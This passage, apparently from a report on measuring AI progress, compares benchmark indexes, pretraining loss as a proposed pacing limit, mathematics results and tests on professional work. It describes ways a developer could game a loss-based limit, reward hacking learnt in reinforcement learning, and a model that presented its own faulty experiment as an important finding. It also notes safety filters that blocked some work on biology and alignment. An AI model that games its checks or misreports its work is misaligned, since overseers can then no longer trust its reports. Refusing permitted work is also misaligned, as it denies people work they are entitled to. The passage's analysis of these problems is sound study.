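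Defenders of a general index can reply that this standard is too high. Psychologists still disagree about what causes the general factor in human test scores, but the factor is useful anyway because it predicts how people do on tests they have not yet taken. The benchmark average is useful in a similar way, since it predicted about three-quarters of the variance in scores on work benchmarks that Zhu had left out. Anyone guessing how a model will do on a new benchmark should start from its ECI, whatever the cause of the correlations.

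This reply is persuasive for new benchmarks that resemble the earlier ones. Gains from a developer's work on many tests at once will appear in such a benchmark, so the forecast will be right even in the contingent world. The forecast is less secure for work that differs from all the earlier benchmarks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of the index in November 2026 both fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

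## Using text-prediction error as a measure of intelligence

A benchmark index reflects only the tasks that somebody chose to test, and developers can work on those tasks directly. Some researchers would rather measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which is the ability that pretraining itself improves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies adopt this as a shared measure, and he published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's figures and three objections.

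### Loss and perplexity

Before each token of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like", and the researcher looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The researcher does this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. For tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

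loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n, and perplexity = e^loss.

If a model gives "really" a probability of 10%, "like" 40% and "chocolate" 5%, the negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.92 and 3.00. Their average, the loss, is 2.07, which corresponds to a perplexity of 7.9. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about eight equally likely tokens. A second model that differs only in giving "chocolate" 10% has a loss of 1.84 and a perplexity of 6.3. No model could reach a loss of zero on ordinary text, because the preceding words don't fully determine the next one.

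OpenAI measures its models' loss on code from its own software, which the models did not train on. Code is usually easier to predict than prose, so the figures are lower than in the chocolate example. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, and the last two columns of the table give the converted values.

| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
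|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | about 50% |

The fall in prediction error from 0.99 to 0.76 is an average per token. Over 100 tokens the difference adds up to 23, and e²³ is about ten billion. The later model therefore gives a typical 100-token passage a probability about ten billion times higher than GPT-3.5 did.

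### Why a better predictor might be more intelligent

Pachocki argues that the many techniques in modern AI, each aimed at a particular ability, mostly harness intelligence that comes from the single, simpler process of training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large dataset. He writes that, from a distance, these techniques make AI look like other software.

The equivalence between prediction and compression comes from information theory. A program can compress a file by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones, so a better predictor produces a smaller file. Reducing the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 would reduce the compressed file from 1.43 to 1.10 bits per token, making it 23% smaller.

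Learning simple patterns, such as spelling, common phrases and the layout of a program, helps a model compress text, but the gains from these patterns run out early. Solving problems that appear in the text helps it compress further. For example, doing a calculation helps a model predict the last line, and knowing what was wrong with a program helps it predict how a programmer fixed the bug. Ordinary text contains many such small problems, so nobody has to write them as a test.

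Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, makes this idea more exact, following an earlier proposal by Barnett and Besiroglu. Liu argues that lowering a model's loss is equivalent to lengthening the time it survives a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's writing from a person's. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss on human text, and the gap between this minimum and the model's loss measures how much evidence each token gives a perfect judge. If the gap is 0.1 and the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, the judge will need on average (ln 100)/0.1, or about 46, tokens of human text to conclude that the model did not write it. If the gap is 0.05, the judge will need about 92.

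The same essay estimated that scaling up GPT until it could write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Less than three years later, models were producing groundbreaking mathematics for a tiny fraction of that. A model can find a proof without being able to write a whole paper that no judge could tell from a person's, so how far a model is from perfect prediction is a poor guide to when it will gain a particular ability.

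### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki prefers loss to a collection of task scores because he thinks post-training and harnesses mostly draw out abilities the model gained in pretraining. If so, a task score also depends on the choice of tasks and on the skill of the people who drew out those abilities, whereas loss measures the pretrained model directly. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that lower loss accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

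Pachocki also wants to use loss to control the pace of development. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. If the loss limit were 0.70, for example, a company whose next model was likely to reach 0.69 would have to reach the milestone before training it.

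The proposal has become more urgent because loss has recently started falling faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one.

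This does not mean that OpenAI's models are gaining capability seven times as fast. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from about 153 in November 2025 to 174 a year later. That is roughly one and a half times the usual rise of 14 points a year, even without adjusting for changes in how Epoch estimated the scores.

Some of the acceleration could also be a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, though the blog doubts it. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of test text. Ord has also pointed out that recent models are trained with more emphasis on code. Adding more code to pretraining will lower a model's loss on code, whether or not the model gets better at anything else. Benchmark gains are ambiguous in the same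 way when developers add material similar to the benchmark to the training data.

It is also hard to predict which capabilities a model will have at a given loss. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying of OpenAI's chart that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Pachocki can identify 0.76 as the loss at which the mathematical results began only because they have already happened. A limit at 0.70 would rest on a guess about what models with a lower loss could do.

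### What loss misses after pretraining

Kaplan welcomes the publication of OpenAI's data and calls loss "an excellent research tool". Companies can use it, for example, to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. He objects to basing a limit on loss, first because it does not reflect progress from reinforcement learning (RL).

His main example uses four OpenAI models that Anthropic scored on its own capability index. For models on both indexes, Anthropic's scores are close to Epoch's. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, gives the index scores. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary that Claude wrote for a Japanese website, adds the approximate losses.

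| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, which suggests that OpenAI built them on the same pretrained model or very similar ones. But o1 learnt through RL to reason at length before answering, and scored 15.5 points higher. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points, about a year and a half of progress at the rate Epoch measured for the best models. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable.

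Anthropic's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The pattern holds for most of the period OpenAI's chart covers. Loss changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, and Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores about 24 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index, and almost none of that gain is visible in loss.

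Pachocki accepts part of this point, since he says that step-by-step reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. He thinks this makes loss a cleaner measure of pretraining. It also makes loss a bad measure of the finished product, which is what customers use and what could cause harm. But his proposal also mentions other measurements, so the example counts more against a limit on loss alone than against his plan.

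### Why the laboratories' figures can't be compared

OpenAI's and Anthropic's charts both show loss falling over time, but their loss values can't be compared directly. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A loss of 0.8 on repetitive code may be a worse result than 0.9 on difficult code.

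The units differ because companies split text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models give the same file the same total probability, with a negative logarithm of 250. One company's software splits the file into 250 tokens and the other's into 200 longer ones. The first model has a loss per token of 1.00 and the second 1.25, although they predicted the file equally well. The longer tokens would also make any later improvement look 25% bigger, so a steeper curve may not mean faster improvement. OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and critics have asked whether its chart corrects for that.

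Dividing a model's total loss by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. The small trial runs for Olmo 3 used this measure. Choosing the text is harder. If companies agreed on a public collection, copies would soon enter their training data, and a model that had memorised the text would have a very low loss. Private text would avoid this, but a company is unlikely to give its private code to a rival. An independent evaluator could keep a fresh collection and test every model on it, if the companies provided the probabilities their models assign to the text.

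### Gaming a limit

Companies normally want their numbers to look better, but if there were a limit on how low a model's loss could go, a company that wanted to continue development would have a reason to make its loss look worse. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan argues that changes to training could raise the measured loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns a probability of zero to every token containing that letter. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, however capable it is.

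A developer could also use a less conspicuous trick, such as making a model with a loss of 0.76 put a fifth of its probability on tokens that almost never occur. Every correct token would then get only 80% of its former probability, which would add −ln 0.8, or 0.22, to the loss and bring it to 0.98, about the same as GPT-3.5's. When customers used the model, the developer's software would discard the useless tokens, restoring the original probabilities. An auditor who looked at the probabilities would catch something this crude, but might miss a change to the training data with a similar effect.

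A company that wants to advertise a low loss could pretrain heavily on text that resembles the test text, such as earlier versions of its own software. A shared measure would therefore need rules against artificially raising or lowering the loss. These would be harder to enforce than benchmark rules, because outsiders can't run the pretrained versions of closed models.

### Pushing development into reinforcement learning

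Even if every company reported its loss honestly, a limit would shift their spending. A company barred from improving pretraining further could still buy more RL environments, train longer on them and let the model reason for longer. Kaplan thinks this would be worse than it sounds, because he considers RL more likely to make models behave in ways their developers did not intend.

According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and says it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is plausible because RL reinforces any cheat that the grading program accepts, whereas pretraining only teaches the model to continue text. But oaoage reports that Anthropic calls its evidence preliminary and circumstantial, and the company has not compared two otherwise equal models that reached the same capability through different kinds of training.

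Lorica notes another weakness that Anthropic raised. While a limit is in force, companies can keep looking for better ways to train models. When it ends, they could apply several improvements at once, and loss would fall much faster than it would have without the limit.

In addition to loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers that a limit is meant to prevent. They also bring back the problems of benchmarks, since somebody has to choose the tasks and a model may have been trained on them.

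### How much would a cap slow progress?

Ivanov tried to estimate how much models improve when their text prediction does not. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Their parameters can be downloaded, so he could run the pretrained version of each model and read off its probabilities on the same text. All the text dated from after the models' training data ended, and he corrected for differences in how the models split text into tokens.

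He then fitted each finished model's ECI score to a straight-line formula,

ECI = α − β × loss + γ × release date.

At the same loss, models' scores rose by 6.9 points a year (γ, 95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the gain at the same loss was 52% as large (interval 35% to 75%). The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

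If the same relation held under a cap, the best models would gain about 14 points in two years instead of 27. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, but that this might still be worthwhile. The slowdown could be smaller, because the estimate comes from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining, and under a cap they would probably put more into RL and longer reasoning. It could also be larger if those methods soon reached the limits of a fixed pretrained model. This is plausible on Raschka's account of training, in which pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

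Ivanov measured loss on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, and got nearly the same result each time. This is some evidence against the objection that OpenAI's use of code badly distorts the figures in its chart.

As he acknowledges, his result may not apply to closed models. The sample of nineteen models is also small, and when he restricted the data, for example to a single developer, the estimate moved more, though 52% stayed within the error range. That figure may also be too high. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight models are more heavily tuned to benchmarks, and if this tuning increased during the 18 months, their ECI scores would rise at a fixed loss even without any gain in general capability. If it added two points a year to both trends, removing it would leave 4.9 and 11.3 points, and the ratio would drop to 43%.

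### Loss beside benchmarks

A benchmark score depends on a few hundred chosen questions, whereas loss covers every token in a text, including parts nobody would think of testing. Loss doesn't require multiple-choice questions or a program to mark answers, and it reflects small improvements long before a model can solve a hard problem. Training on the published questions of GSM8K would raise a model's GSM8K score but do little to lower its loss on unrelated code.

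Averaging over every token also hides the few that matter most. In a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem, one step may determine whether the rest is right. If a model's probability for the correct step rises from 1% to 50%, it goes from almost always failing there to succeeding half the time, but its average loss falls by only (ln 50)/1,000, or about 0.004. Slightly better prediction of bracket placement in code would lower the average loss by the same amount.

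Equal drops in loss do not necessarily mean equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares loss to a person's reaction time, which is related to intelligence but does not change in proportion to it. Drops in loss are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the error that could still be removed if the minimum is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30.

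Loss is most useful for working out where a benchmark gain came from. If a company's new model scores higher and its pretrained version also predicts varied, unseen text better, the improvement probably came from pretraining and is less likely to be confined to the tested tasks. If the loss has not changed, the gain came from post-training, the harness or tuning to the tests. The gain may still be large and general, as o1's was, but only results on tasks the developer did not train for can show that.

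## Comparing benchmark gains with results outside the tests

If a benchmark's scores reflect an ability that matters, models that score higher should also do more of the work that people want done regardless of any test, such as proving theorems, fixing bugs and writing usable reports. Universities check entrance exams in a similar way, by finding out whether students with high marks later do better in their courses.

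A good outside check on benchmark gains is a result that somebody wanted for its own sake and that the people who normally judge such work accept by their usual standard. For a bug fix, those people are the project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into the software. A demonstration that an AI company designs for its own product launch meets neither condition.

To interpret a result outside the tests, as with a benchmark score, readers need to know how many attempts the model made. Such results also depend on people and organisations, so a disappointing one is not always due to the model.

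### Open problems in mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check. Benjamin Todd, a writer who expected faster AI progress than most forecasters, predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 94% by September, as Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems.

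OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, so high scores from its models could partly reflect familiarity with the test. Open problems don't raise this doubt, because they have no known answer for a model to memorise.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The ranking makes this a good criterion, since it reflects what mathematicians were already interested in.

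The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's Claude models. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

An earlier release from OpenAI gives a better idea of how often models fail. On 6 October, the company published work on 372 open problems, with full solutions to 63% of them and solutions to special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). But OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the full solutions cover roughly 6% of those it tried. A near-perfect score on FrontierMath is therefore compatible with failing on most open problems, some of which may be far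 harder than anything in the test.

The typical result in that release took about three hours of a ChatGPT Pro subscriber's computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The largest results needed more. OpenAI said it had not used its standard procedure for a proof that confined the zeros of the Riemann zeta function to a narrower strip, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also guided Claude's approach to the full hypothesis. An ordinary subscription probably won't produce proofs of that kind.

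Specialists recognised ideas in the October proofs but had not expected some of the ways they were used. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. The technique and two papers that had used it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considered as different as could be. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

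The Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". If that were true, the results would fail as an outside criterion. The objection has some force as a criticism of OpenAI's conduct, but mathematicians had posed these problems and worked on them for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) said he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expected practical uses to follow if mathematicians came to understand the papers' new ideas.

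These results are strong evidence that FrontierMath scores rose largely because the models got better at mathematics. The problems were open, so there were no answers to leak, and Lean rejects any proof with a gap, so the models couldn't succeed by guessing what a grader wants. The models also solved a wide range of problems. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had been on questions posed by one mathematician, Paul Erdős, but the October results covered most broad areas of mathematics. Counterexamples, which a model can sometimes find by searching, made up a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

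Mathematics is the field where we should most expect test scores and outside results to agree, because developers can use the same proof checker to reward correct steps in training, discard failed attempts during a search and verify the finished proof. Success in mathematics therefore makes it more plausible that benchmark gains are real in other fields where a program can check the whole result. It is much weaker evidence about work where people disagree over what a good result looks like, which includes most paid work.

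### Testing paid work directly

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, was an early large attempt to test models directly on professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues had experienced professionals write tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a legal brief or an engineering design. Each task came with the necessary files and a finished example by a professional. Other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with the professional's, without knowing which was which. In the original 2025 results, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons.

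This is closer to the usual standard than an answer key, because the judges consider everything that matters in the finished document, including its clarity and layout. But the model gets a single attempt and instructions that set out what the client wants, whereas a worker often has to find out what the client needs. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions so that it had to work out more of the context itself.

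GDPval chose its occupations from the industries that contribute most to the US economy. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mistake, arguing that the effects of AI are concentrated in a few fields and that many tasks don't justify the price of a leading model. Its benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. That selection is reasonable for testing what the strongest models can do at the hardest work, but GDPval's broader selection is more useful for estimating how much of the economy a model could affect.

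Neither selection covers most jobs. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with an official list of 18,797 tasks that make up American occupations. The benchmarks cover 924 of these tasks, or about 5%. They reach 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. The map counts only public agent benchmarks that models have not yet mastered, so it leaves out older tests. Mercor sells data for building new benchmarks.

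A test drawn from real work may also demand something other than the job does, as a second Mercor study illustrates. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports that the company gave 12 licensed accountants simplified versions of four tasks from its accounting benchmark. Each task required them to search a company's files for the right numbers and produce a table of month-end results. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes. The accountants averaged about 37%, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours.

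The accountants averaged about five and a half years of experience, so a mean score of 37% can't mean they were unable to do their jobs. Mercor had originally designed the tasks to make models fail, by adding requirements that were easy to miss and affected later figures. One overlooked number could ruin a score. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company. Barton concludes that the tasks tested close attention to files and instructions, which models excel at, and left out work such as talking to clients.

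The result means that a model can far exceed the human score on an accounting benchmark without being able to replace an accountant. It is still economically important, because firms pay people to do a lot of careful searching through files.

### Epoch's Automation Reports

Epoch AI used a more demanding criterion, whether models could do its employees' work to the standard it expects of them. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research project design. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

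*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch graded AI models' work by hand, against the requirements it would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. According to the paper, Epoch would have rejected every task or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

The models often made errors of judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but put too much information in its chart, while an Epoch designer had made a simple one. Models did better at coding and data analysis, where the instructions defined the task more clearly.

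A score of 65% doesn't mean the models saved 65% of the work, because somebody still has to find and fix the faults. Even a high score can leave most tasks in need of correction. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 on only 36% of tasks (0.95²⁰). If the chance is 99%, it will meet all 20 on 82% of tasks. A rise of four points in the average score would therefore more than double the amount of work an employer could use without corrections.

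This may be why economic effects can lag behind rising scores and then appear quickly in particular tasks. Epoch had already removed one task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt.

In November, Hong tested six models, including the newly released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level when analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

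The two leading models scored almost the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) but 17 points apart on Epoch's tasks. Their order was reversed on GDPx.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 174 | about the same |
| Epoch's work tasks, requirements met | 82% | 65% |
| GDPx | 16.4% | 19.3% |

Astra's lead on GDPx is smaller than the standard error of the difference between the two scores, which is nearly 4 points if each of the 206 tasks counts as a pass or a fail. Both companies' safety filters also blocked some of the work in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment, so the totals partly reflect refusals.

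The 17-point difference on Epoch's tasks is harder to dismiss, but it is based on few tasks. If the difference between two models typically varied by 25 points from one task to another, an average over 11 tasks, the number in the October test, would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would be a little more than twice that. The tasks also come from one small research organisation with its own tastes, and its employees may be strict when judging whether a machine could do their jobs. The result gives a buyer who needs research reports a good reason to try both models before choosing, but it doesn't establish that Fable is better at office work in general.

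### Code that maintainers would accept

Software allows a more direct comparison, because the same code can be tested by a program and judged by the people who would have to maintain it. For *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real tasks from two open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of the tasks. When METR's reviewers read the code, they found no solution that a maintainer could have accepted without changes.

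The main function often worked, but the agent left out documentation, wrote too few tests or ignored the project's conventions. METR estimated that a programmer would need about 26 minutes on average to repair a solution that had passed the tests. That is far less than most of these tasks would take from scratch, so the agent's work could have been useful even though none of it was ready.

In a follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR studied SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports. A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's tests.

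The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Reviewers disagree with each other and standards change over time, so even a perfect programmer would be unlikely to reach 100%. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI changes by 68%. For example, if the maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%. The estimate that about half of the passing changes would be rejected already includes this adjustment.

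METR's comparison shows that a SWE-bench score overstates how often a model produces code that is ready to use. The scores are still somewhat informative, since newer models also did better in the maintainers' reviews. Human programmers normally revise their work after a review, but the models had no chance to do so. The models also dated from 2024 and 2025. Those of late 2026 may have closed much of the gap, but only a new review by maintainers could establish how much.

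### More code, fewer extra releases

Users benefit from accepted code only when somebody releases it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management.

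If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity (2.8/1.3, or about 2.2 times). Some of the extra activity may have gone into better software, and some may have been wasted. Faster coding also speeds up only part of the process. Suppose writing code takes a quarter of the time between an idea and a release, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing it and fixing problems. Even if AI made the writing instantaneous, the team could produce at most a third more releases.

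A 30% rise in releases is substantial compared with the effect of most new tools. But it is a poor measure of the model's ability, because the rise would stay near 30% even if the model wrote perfect code, as long as reviewers worked at the same speed. Downloads are an even less direct measure, since they also depend on how many programs people have the time or desire to use.

### Why scores and results diverge

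Sutskever blamed narrow training on benchmark-like tasks, which could account for part of the gap. The different results for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's tasks fit this explanation, because two models with the same practical ability should perform similarly there. Kan and colleagues rank Astra first but find OpenAI's newest models extremely unpleasant to work with. They blame very heavy reinforcement learning and poor examples in supervised training, though as outsiders they are guessing how OpenAI trained the model.

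The mathematical results count against the strongest version of this explanation. A model that could solve only problems like those it had practised would not have solved hundreds that had defeated specialists. At least in mathematics, training on gradable problems can evidently help a model solve problems well beyond those it practised. It may help much less with other kinds of task, such as deciding which of ten findings a reader needs to know.

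Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, distinguish tasks whose results can be verified, such as proving a theorem, from open-ended tasks, such as designing an informative experiment. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two. This distinction fits both AI's success in mathematics and the pattern of errors at Epoch.

In an example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional tax work, a client who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would qualify her for a tax exemption on up to $250,000 of profit, but it did not tell her that she would lose the exemption if the sale was delayed past the end of August 2027. A program that compared the agent's answer with a stored one would give it full marks, but a good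 adviser would have mentioned the deadline.

Benchmarks and reinforcement learning both favour answers that a program can check, so judgement of this kind is hard to test and train. A model could do the grading, but one that rates its own output above better human work would reinforce the wrong habits. Experts can write detailed lists of requirements, as Surge and Epoch do, but this costs much more and covers only the faults they think of.

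It is less certain that the gap is growing. The leading Claude model scored 65% on Epoch's October test and 82% on its November test, which would be rapid progress on fairly open-ended work if Epoch graded the two alike. Astra's successor stayed at 65%. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defined as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. The remaining weaknesses will be harder to measure, and in his view they are also harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

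Models may also fail because they lack context. An employee knows which client dislikes long reports and why the last project failed, and most of this knowledge is unwritten. A model that fails without it may be able to do the task once someone supplies it. The accountants in Mercor's study were at a similar disadvantage, and their low scores illustrate how people also do badly when tested outside their normal surroundings.

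A lack of context can't fully explain Epoch's results, because the models had about as much context as a new employee. GPT-6 Astra didn't need inside knowledge to see that an output limit had caused its experiment to fail. Finding missing information is also part of most jobs, so failing to ask a question or look in a shared folder is a weakness in the model, unless the test gave it no way to find out, in which case the test is at fault.

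Benchmark gains may also fail to produce results outside the tests because organisations change slowly, which would not imply a weakness in the model. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. This applies even to AI companies. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, reports that Anthropic's study of its own workforce found that the agent in an interactive session with Claude spends 80% of the time idle, waiting for a person to answer. A model that worked twice as fast would shorten such a session by only 10%.

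Organisational delay can often be separated from the other causes by assessing the work before the organisation acts on it. When maintainers reject code or Epoch's staff reject a report, the work itself is inadequate, and faster management would not help. The delay is organisational if acceptable code waits three weeks for a review. The study by Demirer and colleagues can't fully distinguish the two problems, because a low number of releases could result from slow reviewing or from code that needed a lot of repair.

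Epoch partly automated its basic charts once Fable 5.1 could make acceptable ones. It could do this quickly because it is a small group whose staff study AI. A bank or a hospital would also have to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, so the effects of an equally capable model might not appear in its productivity figures for years.

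## When capability scores become the main goal of development

At Epoch AI, models were worst at the kind of judgement that is hardest to score. Some critics think this happens when developers treat capability scores as the goal. Their concern combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that developers work less on qualities that have no score, that measures of safety may rise only because capability does, and that competition rewards capability sooner than judgement, honesty or safety.

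### What researchers and companies report

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined the values expressed in the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading conferences, as the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises. Performance was the most common value, expressed in 87% of the papers, according to the 2021 draft cited in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). Building on earlier work came second. In her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane argues that values such as accuracy and efficiency seem purely technical but are not politically neutral.

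The study is only indirect evidence of neglect, because it records what researchers wrote about, not how they divided their effort. Even a paper on making models more honest would report how well its method performed. The papers also predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of priorities inside AI companies today.

Stanford HAI's 2026 index checked which of nine capability benchmarks and nine safety and responsibility benchmarks the developers of seven leading models had reported. The safety and responsibility benchmarks covered bias, security and factual accuracy, among other things. The developers had published 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only five of the 63 for safety and responsibility. OpenAI reported eight capability benchmarks and one safety and responsibility benchmark for GPT-5.2. Anthropic reported eight and three for Claude Opus 4.5, and no other model had more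 than two safety and responsibility results.

This gap is in what companies publish, and the gap in the work they do may be much smaller. Stanford HAI says that companies test safety internally and hire people to attack their models, but rarely publish results on shared tests. Some qualities are also hard to score in a way that suits every use. A fairness measure designed for hiring, for example, may make no sense in medical diagnosis. Even so, buyers can quickly compare these models on graduate science but can't compare them on resistance to harmful requests, so a developer that improves this resistance has less evidence to show them.

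### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

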